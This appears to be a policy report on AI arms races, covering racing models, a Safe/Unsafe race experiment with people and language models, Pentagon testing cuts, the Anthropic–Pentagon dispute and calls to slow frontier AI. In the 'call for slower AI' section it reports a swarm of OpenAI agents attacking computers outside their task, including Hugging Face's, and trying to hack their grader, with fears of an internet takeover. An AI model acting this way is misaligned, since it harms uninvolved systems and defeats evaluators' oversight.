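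In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. The same thing can happen in the two-state game. If *D* is 300, two hasty states each lose 20 on average, so both would be better off if the technology did not exist. But a state that became careful while its rival stayed hasty would lose 28 on average, so both stay hasty.

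A government may believe its own warnings about AI and still race, because it may think that stopping alone would make things worse. Its decision to race is therefore weak evidence that it thinks the technology is safe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work. They therefore do not conclude that restricting developers' resources always helps.

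### How much slower would a common rule be?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to put numbers on the problem. Each of *N* laboratories chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. It accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the total danger by at least:

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. A rule that applied to all the laboratories would need a cut of only *r*, because no laboratory would gain or lose a lead.

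With three laboratories, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, a racing laboratory would accept a month's delay only if it cut the danger by about 8.3%, 33 times what a common rule would require. About 0.5 percentage points of the difference come from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. The two effects also reinforce each other, because the contest would tempt each laboratory much less if it counted all the danger it added.

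In this example, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of a disaster is 75%. A rule that applies to all the laboratories lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow down a little and the chance falls to 57%.

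Requiring laboratories to devote more computing power to safety helps less than it seems to, partly because they respond by racing harder. If every laboratory has to raise the share it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of a disaster falls from 75% to 54%.

Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and chose *κ* so that the model would reproduce a race of that speed. These figures are therefore not forecasts, and the model is not evidence that laboratories are racing. A common rule still lowers the risk if the chance of a disaster at full speed is only 25%, cutting it to about 4%.

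The models differ on whether competitors slow down when one of them does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that competitors may slow down or speed up in response to a small change, depending on the size of the prize. In the two-state game, a state's firm commitment to care works if *D* is between 87.5 and 500, because the rival's best response is to take care too. If *D* is below 87.5, the rival exploits the commitment.

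### What people did in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, paired them, and told each to act for a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, each participant chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and could then end at any time, and whoever was ahead won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

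Two people who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Yet participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two groups. Overall, from the second round onwards, they chose it 58% of the time.

The two-state game suggests one reason why the 60% and 90% groups behaved alike. If participants had to choose Safe or Unsafe once for the whole race, those in the 10% group would do better with Unsafe whatever the other person chose. Those in the other two groups would do better by copying the other person. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% makes the setback much worse, but participants would still need to trust the other person to choose Safe before choosing it themselves.

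After allowing for race position and other factors, participants' odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if their opponent had just chosen it. Their general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han report that participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but they do not give a percentage. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out each person's first choice. After a participant's own Unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

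The experiment's rules may also explain some of the effect. Only participants who won or tied could suffer a setback, so choosing Unsafe carried no risk for those who stayed behind. A state that is behind in a real race would not have this protection if its haste could cause a disaster for everyone. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition.

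### What language models did in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe in the first five rounds, averaged over the three levels of risk.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
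| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Averages can obscure large differences in behaviour. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, a much sharper response to risk than people showed. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but 52% of its games fitted none of the common patterns of play the researchers identified, a higher share than for people or any other model.

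In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84% and 87%, so its position made little difference. Telling a model in the prompt how much risk it liked had a far larger effect than its position. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. With bolder descriptions, GPT-5-nano was more likely to choose Unsafe when leading than when last.

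Pham and colleagues also doubt that models always understand the game. They tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The study shows how much AI advisers might differ in a race and how easily a prompt could change their advice, but it provides little evidence of what governments would do.

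### How realistic are the assumptions?

The models mostly assume that safety slows a competitor down. But testing military technology often improves its performance too, because a drone that attacks the wrong target is both unsafe and ineffective. In the two-state game, a state facing a careful rival no longer benefits from rushing if doing so gives it less than a 62.5% chance of winning. Horowitz's point that armed forces want weapons that work is therefore a serious objection to the theory.

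The pressure to cut safety affects some kinds of safety more than others. A commander will notice if a drone often misses, and competition rewards the state that fixes the problem. A flaw that appears once in 10,000 days, or only in a nuclear crisis, barely affects performance in exercises, so competition gives states the least reason to test for such flaws. No theoretical model can show whether armed forces have actually lowered their standards.

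States are also made up of people and institutions with different interests. A minister may gain a promotion from fielding a system early, while a disaster would harm the whole country. If a disaster would do 600 units of harm to the country but the ministry counts only a tenth of that, the ministry will always be hasty even though the country should always be careful. Divisions can also protect safety, for example if engineers refuse to approve a system or a parliament withholds money. The models leave out both effects, so they could overstate or understate the danger from a particular government.

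States also don't know the true risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one does. The most optimistic developer may then deploy the system even if nobody would knowingly take a large risk.

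Many military races have no final winner. A state that fields a better drone this year may lose its lead next year, so being first is worth less than 100 and its rival has time to respond. Suppose the two-state game repeats every year, *D* is 50, and each state will be hasty forever once the other has been. A state that cheats gets 56 this year instead of 50, but only 30 in every later year. It does better by staying careful as long as it values each year at least 23% as much as the year before. That threshold is fairly low, but the calculation assumes that each state soon finds out when the other cheats, and that neither expects a lead big enough to end the competition.

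The last important assumption is that everyone suffers equally from a disaster. If the whole cost falls on the state whose system failed, the game changes:

- Haste still pays against a careful rival if *D* is below 87.5.
- Haste pays against a hasty rival only if *D* is below 200, instead of 500.

*The Suicide Region* (2025) argues that a race to AGI can stop only if developers would themselves suffer the harm from a disaster. That may not be enough on its own, since people in the experiment often chose Unsafe when the setback would have hurt only them. Still, it should matter to governments, because many failures of military AI would mainly hurt the state that caused them. An army whose autonomous vehicles fire on its own soldiers has a strong reason to test them better, even if its enemy does not. But if a flawed warning system leads one state to launch nuclear weapons by mistake, the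 state it attacks suffers first, however carefully that state tested its own system.

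## Are armed forces lowering their safety standards for AI?

The American armed forces have weakened some of the checks on their AI systems since 2025, although most of the written rules on testing remain in force. The Pentagon's leaders now treat delay as a greater danger than flawed AI and have halved the office that independently tests weapons. No public evidence shows that any AI weapon skipped a required test or failed because of these changes. Outsiders know much less about China and Russia, so it is unclear whether rivals are lowering safety standards in response to each other.

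### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected.

Both kinds of weapon must pass hardware and software tests, then realistic trials against an opponent that adapts. Testers look for unexpected behaviour and retest after important changes. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions.

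Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before use. In the first review, the officials check that the design leaves people enough control, that lawyers have examined it and that there is a plan for testing. In the second, they check the test results, operator training and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service. If a weapon's software, targets or surroundings change substantially, it needs new reviews.

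Some autonomous weapons, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, are exempt from the senior reviews. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews when a military need is urgent, but the weapons must still be tested.

The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or other systems that are not weapons. Software that only advises commanders can therefore influence hundreds of strikes a day without senior review, because a person formally chooses each target.

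An independent office called DOT&E (Director, Operational Test and Evaluation) approves the test plans for major weapons and judges the results. Its independence matters because the people running a weapons programme want their weapon to pass.

It is hard to tell how much the senior reviews have restrained anyone. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review. A law passed in 2024 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, but the public cannot easily compare the number of reviews over time.

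### What would show that standards are falling?

The clearest signs of lower safety standards would be fewer tests, fewer testers, more waived reviews and earlier use of unfinished systems, but each can have an innocent explanation. If the army and the navy run the same safety test on the same radar, dropping one saves time and loses little, whereas dropping a test that would have revealed a new fault is much worse.

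*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) describes how schedule pressure cut testing of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. The programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous kind of airflow around the rotors. In April 2000 that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 people.

If a fault appears in 2% of tests, a programme that runs 103 independent tests has an 88% chance of finding it, while one that runs 33 has a 49% chance. Either programme could still report that its aircraft had passed every test.

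A rise in accidents would be stronger evidence of falling safety standards than a drop in testing, but only if researchers could compare the number of accidents with how much the armed forces used each system. An increase in drone crashes could simply mean that there were more drones. Accidents are also common without AI. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces.

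### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. The strategy does not define alignment or limit this claim to low-risk uses.

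Whether Hegseth is right to favour speed depends on how the AI is used. Suppose a system that shoots down drones would save ten soldiers a month, and three more months of testing would prevent five deaths from malfunctions. Using it immediately would save 25 more lives than waiting. For software that assesses warnings of a nuclear attack, a three-month delay would probably do little harm, while one error could kill millions of people.

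The strategy contains several specific measures:

- It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers".
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not set by law.
- The armed forces should be able to use new AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- Officials must measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions.

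The board may be the most important of these. It can waive policies, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy, so the board might be able to waive the reviews that the directive requires, although the strategy never mentions the directive. The board cannot waive the operational tests that the law requires before major weapons enter full production.

The 30-day target makes testing harder because a new general-purpose model can behave unexpectedly in one task after doing well in another. GPT-5.2, for example, almost never recommended nuclear use in one set of tests but escalated repeatedly in Payne's war games with deadlines. But a newer model may be more reliable than the one it replaces, so slow updates also carry risks. The risk of updating quickly depends largely on whether the Pentagon keeps the old model in dangerous uses until it has tested the new one there. The measurements Hegseth ordered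 would quickly show a delay, but he did not order a similar count of errors or accidents.

Later orders have both strengthened and weakened checks. In June 2026 the White House ordered agencies to speed up their use of AI while keeping "rigorous" testing (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, but no update had been publicly reported when the deadline passed in early September. Under a clearer safeguard that took effect that month, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person must review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical code, and developers remain responsible for the result.

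A September memo on defences against drones is a more mixed case. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a change creates new risk. This mostly removes duplication. But the memo also sets a ten-day target for legal reviews and allows temporary approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation, which gives them a reason to approve it when they are busy.

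The Pentagon also expects people to do less in targeting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the armed forces revised their targeting doctrine in April 2026. The revised doctrine describes people starting actions at present, and AI starting them in the future while people monitor it. The Pentagon replied that a human always takes part in critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Both accounts can be true, since the new chapter concerns the future.

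### Fewer people to check

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the independent testing office from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

The armed services still run most of the tests themselves, so halving the office mainly reduces the number of people who can reject a weak test plan or challenge a favourable result. The Pentagon has since asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

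Some redundancy may well have existed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's general testing policies did not fully follow good practice, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. The policies for software and urgent purchases came closer than those for major weapons, so faster programmes can be better tested. But early and repeated testing needs more contact between testers and developers, which is difficult with half the staff.

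In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use. The office that helps staff apply the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three were in post by February 2026.

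This is good evidence of poor oversight but weaker evidence of decline. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the GAO had no earlier survey to compare them with. The principles are also guidance, so officials can depart from them without breaking a rule. Still, the Pentagon told the GAO it was unlikely to fill the empty posts. It later agreed to address the staff shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

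Congress has proposed stronger rules but has not yet passed them. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the reviews in Directive 3000.09 into law, so a board that can waive only policies could not waive them. The bill would make the independent testing office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work under realistic conditions. It would also create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would supply much of the evidence now missing. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

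The House passed its own defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate failed to start debate on its version, and by mid-November staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The bills expire if Congress does not finish before 3 January 2027. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote much of the language on autonomous weapons, is then in line to chair the Senate committee and could try again.

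### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon used Anthropic's model Claude on classified work. Anthropic would not drop its bans on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. But the January strategy required contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", and Hegseth insisted on those terms.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Associated Press's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) explains that this label is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it included similar principles.

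Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the ban and the label later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation made under a different law. Neither early ruling settled the case. The government did not act as if Claude were a tool of sabotage. American forces used it through Maven in the war with Iran, and the NSA kept using Mythos.

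Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance at home was incompatible with democratic values. Only the first objection is about safety, since the second would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. Amodei had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, which suggests that his objection to autonomous weapons was at least partly to the current technology.

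The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight. This is a serious argument, because a company is not accountable to voters and commanders need to know that a supplier will not withdraw a tool during a war. The June presidential memo addressed the fear of withdrawal by telling agencies to ensure that no company could disable or degrade an AI system they relied on. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads the memo as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use of their products. The memo's text refers more narrowly to companies with a repeated pattern of conduct that conflicts with the policy.

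The dispute was mostly about control over policy. Directive 3000.09 already allowed autonomous weapons after testing and review, and the Pentagon could reject Anthropic's conditions without changing its tests. If Altman described OpenAI's agreement accurately, the Pentagon could also accept similar limits when it was satisfied with who would enforce them.

But the outcome still affects safety. Developers often know their models' weaknesses better than the buyer does, and a company that has seen a competitor lose its government work may hesitate to warn that a model is not ready. This would matter less if the Pentagon had its own large independent testing staff.

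### China, Britain, Russia and Ukraine

China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. In 2021 it told the United Nations that military AI should be safe, reliable and under human control. But outsiders have no Chinese equivalent of the GAO's audits to consult, and they cannot see how China's armed forces test their AI systems or how often they reject one.

American officials often assume that China and Russia are less careful. In 2021 a commission set up by Congress predicted that both would probably field AI systems with less rigorous testing than comparable American systems receive. The 2026 presidential memo accuses unnamed competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Neither statement comes with public evidence that standards have fallen. Officials who believe these claims may cut American safeguards in response, even if the claims are false.

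Britain has written more rules for military AI while trying to buy technology faster. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence published a directive on dependable AI, which requires teams to assess risks and get more senior approval for more dangerous projects. The government's 2025 defence review set a three-month target for agreeing contracts to use some new commercial technology. These aims can conflict, but a quick contract need not lead to quick deployment. Too little is public about the tests themselves to say whether standards have fallen.

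Ukraine is the clearest example of a country approving weapons faster under military pressure. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine simplified its approval process for drones, and since 2025 it has invited foreign companies to test weapons at the front. Soldiers can report a fault within hours, and engineers can change the software almost immediately. Drones now cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, so a long delay would have badly harmed Ukraine.

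Combat is a good test of whether a drone can survive jamming but a poor test of whether it can recognise a civilian. An operator usually knows when a drone misses a tank, but if it attacks the wrong vehicle behind enemy lines, its own side may not find out. Russia has also put drones with some AI-based target recognition into use, but it publishes almost nothing about how it approves them or what errors they make.

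### Why competition can also improve safety

The experience of the American company Skydio fits Horowitz's point that armed forces want weapons that work. Skydio sent drones to Ukraine early in the war, but Russian jamming made many of them fly off course or lose contact. Ukrainian forces turned to cheaper Chinese models, while Skydio redesigned its product and tested it in Ukraine. In this case, competition with Russia made reliability more valuable.

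Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of American special operations forces, told a conference in 2026 that he could imagine AI choosing targets, but that people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend". This is more useful evidence than a general promise to use AI responsibly, because it concerns what commanders will need before they use a weapon.

Scharre argues that there is no AI arms race. He uses a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, under which rivals' military spending must grow abnormally fast because of their competition. Normal growth is 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race is above 10%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget.

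American spending has grown since then. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a little over 1% of the total, though this measures something different from the 2020 estimate. The defence bills for 2027 would authorise about 28% more for national defence than the year before. This increase is far above Wallace's threshold even after inflation, but it covers all kinds of weapons and is not yet law. China's announced defence budget has been growing by about 7% a year. Rapid American growth alone would not be an arms race by Wallace's definition.

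Scharre thinks that shortened testing is dangerous even without an arms race, and that a slow bureaucracy does not prevent haste. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from idea to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Frank Kendall, later the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, called that decision "acquisition malpractice".

### A submarine built in a hurry

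The Soviet submarine K-19 is one of the best-known cases of rivalry leading to poor safety. The first nuclear-powered submarine armed with ballistic missiles entered service with the US Navy in December 1959. The Soviet Union hurried to match it with K-19, its first submarine of this kind.

On 4 July 1961, a reactor cooling system failed on the submarine K-19 in the North Atlantic. The submarine had no backup cooling system, so crew members built one from materials on board while exposed to extreme radiation. They stopped the reactor from overheating further, but eight of them died within weeks. The captain, Nikolai Zateyev, later blamed the rush to build the submarine.

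Rivalry explains the timing well, but Soviet politics also mattered. Shipyards had to meet deadlines set by higher authorities, and officers who reported problems had no free press or independent parliament to appeal to.

The Americans faced the same rivalry but eventually raised their standards. In April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people on board. The US Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a strict programme of inspections and records for the parts that keep water out of a submarine and help it surface. Scharre notes that the American submarine force has since had extremely few accidents, while the Soviet and Russian force has had far more. A state therefore need not copy a rival that rushes, although the Americans tightened their rules only after a disaster.

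### Rivalry or domestic politics?

Rivalry best explains the changes closest to combat. The revised targeting doctrine cites adversaries' progress in AI as a reason why American forces may need fully autonomous systems. The counter-drone memo responds to a threat that the war in Ukraine and other recent wars have made obvious. In both cases, an enemy's faster weapons make slow approval more dangerous.

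Domestic politics better explains the cuts to the testing office. The cuts affect ordinary missiles and ships as much as AI, and Hegseth justified them by promising savings. The Osprey's programme manager likewise blamed the missing tests on a funding deadline. A project that has to impress Congress before the next budget may cut corners even if no rival is building anything like it.

A race with China is an especially poor explanation for the ban on Anthropic. A government that cared only about beating China would be reluctant to give up one of the best American models, and the NSA's continued use of Mythos shows how much it would have lost by doing so. A disagreement about who controls military policy explains the ban much better.

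The January strategy has both causes. Hegseth called military AI a race, and he probably meant it. But he also attacked bureaucracy and "social ideology", which the Trump administration targeted in many areas unrelated to China.

The timing of US policy changes is the best evidence that rivalry alone does not lead states to cut safeguards. The United States was already competing intensely with China when the Biden administration issued its principles for responsible AI in 2021 and strengthened Directive 3000.09 in 2023. The rivalry continued after January 2025, but the Pentagon's new leaders drew a different conclusion from it. Domestic politics therefore helps determine whether leaders accept rivalry as a reason to cut safeguards. A slowdown by China would not by itself reverse the cuts that halved the American testing office's staff.

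## What does the race for the most capable AI do to safety rules and to peace?

American leaders use the race with China as an argument against binding safety rules for the most capable AI. Several leading AI companies have asked for a coordinated slowdown, though Anthropic, which proposed it, also wants the United States to stay ahead. The race could also threaten peace if a government that was falling behind attacked its rival's AI projects while it still could. In theory that danger is serious, but such an attack would be hard to aim and might not work.

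### Why general models are different from weapons

Unlike a torpedo, which has one use, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) can help with almost anything a government does. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude models helped American forces choose targets in Iran, found flaws in web browsers and searched foreign networks on the NSA's behalf.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI company founder Alexandr Wang argue that AI could change what makes a country powerful. If AI agents can do the work of skilled people, a country's economic strength will depend on how good its AI is and how many chips are available to run it. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would also speed up all later military research. Anthropic's Dario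 Amodei made a similar case in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk (*Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*). He compared powerful AI to a new country of 10 million people, all as able as Nobel Prize winners, who could control swarms of drones as well as do science.

The race for the most capable AI is harder to regulate than a race for one weapon. An army can delay a missile for more tests without affecting much else, but a safety rule for commercial frontier models can also slow the tools that a country's soldiers, spies and scientists use. Politicians can then treat the rule as a threat to national security.

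### From the AI Action Plan to a call for slower AI

In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July, described a race that America should win. It recommended removing rules that slowed AI and steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws. The plan also supported some safety work, including research into how models work and government tests of whether they could help people build weapons. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

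Much of the pressure in the other direction has come from inside the industry. In an open letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace at which AI builds better AI.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) took up the idea on 12 September and gave two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. A swarm of OpenAI agents had also attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

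He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because competition law restricts such agreements.
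- Democratic governments seek agreements with China that each side can verify.

Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes the possible agreements with China. The easiest would ban certain dangerous uses of AI. A broad limit on the speed of development would be much harder, because each side would gain so much by cheating.

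### "Brakes" and the White House accord

Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's call. Trump rejected it the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate AI. On 26 September, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he put the American lead at a year or more.

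The race may not fully explain Trump's refusal. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he also called the companies' concerns "a hoax". If he thinks the danger is imaginary, he has little reason to regulate even without a rival.

Three days after his remark about brakes, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company promised four layers of checks:

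- controls on what its models can do, including controls to stop them hacking into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". The head of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or standard way of testing models, so a company could choose a lenient evaluator.

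The accord also has no terms on how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, it does not slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much as before by moving faster. The audits could still reduce risk if they led companies to put more effort into safety. For example, finding that a model was hacking other companies' computers would be useful however soon the next model arrived.

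Trump has been much more willing to regulate AI when the rules slow China. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that, days earlier, his government had moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips located in other countries. Rivalry has therefore helped produce strict rules on who may use American chips, but checks on what American laboratories build remain voluntary.

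### What China requires and what it rejects

China has had binding rules on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) since August 2023. Before offering the public a service that could influence opinion, companies must assess its security and register its algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. Many of the required checks concern banned political material, and the 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. A separate government framework discusses losing control of AI, but it is not binding. China therefore checks products before release more strictly than the United States does, but these rules do not limit how quickly a laboratory can build a more powerful model.

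At the White House in September, Xi said AI should always remain under human control. The L.A. Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) quotes an American official who thought this reflected growing concern in China about whether governments could contain the technology. Trump had announced that morning that both he and China wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is".

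Beijing had already rejected Amodei's essay. A foreign ministry spokesperson complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". But the essay also asked the United States to keep advanced chips from China, so these reactions are weak evidence of how Beijing would answer an offer to slow down on equal terms. Beijing would still have a reason to refuse such an offer, because China would stay behind for longer if both countries slowed by the same amount.

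### Who gains from calling it a race?

Politicians who dislike regulation can use the race to avoid arguing about whether a particular rule is sensible. Companies can use it to ask for government support and restrictions on foreign competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. People's Daily Online, a Chinese state media outlet, made a similar complaint in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

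David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Amodei of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to benefit the companies it is supposed to control. Established companies can afford to comply with complicated rules that would cripple a newcomer. Trump asked when business leaders had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit.

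This charge fits some proposals better than others. Chip controls would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and outside audits would cost a large company little, but a speed limit would bind the leading companies most. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, suggested a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and wider pacing of the most advanced models. After a large advance, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to help build the next one. A company trying to protect its lead would have little reason to propose that rule, unless it expected its rivals to overtake it.

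Sacks also told the companies to slow down if they were frightened and to stop pretending they needed permission. That is fair criticism of any company that calls for restraint while doing nothing itself. But in Gan's model, one laboratory slowing down alone lowers the risk far less than a rule for all of them would. Huang, who then ran Nvidia, dismissed the warnings as overblown, but he had his own interests because his company sold chips to the competitors.

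Some people who take the danger seriously make a different criticism. Amodei says Anthropic can pull other companies towards better safety practices, and can do so more powerfully from the front. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this also encourages the others to race towards superintelligence. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit if even Anthropic's practices are inadequate.

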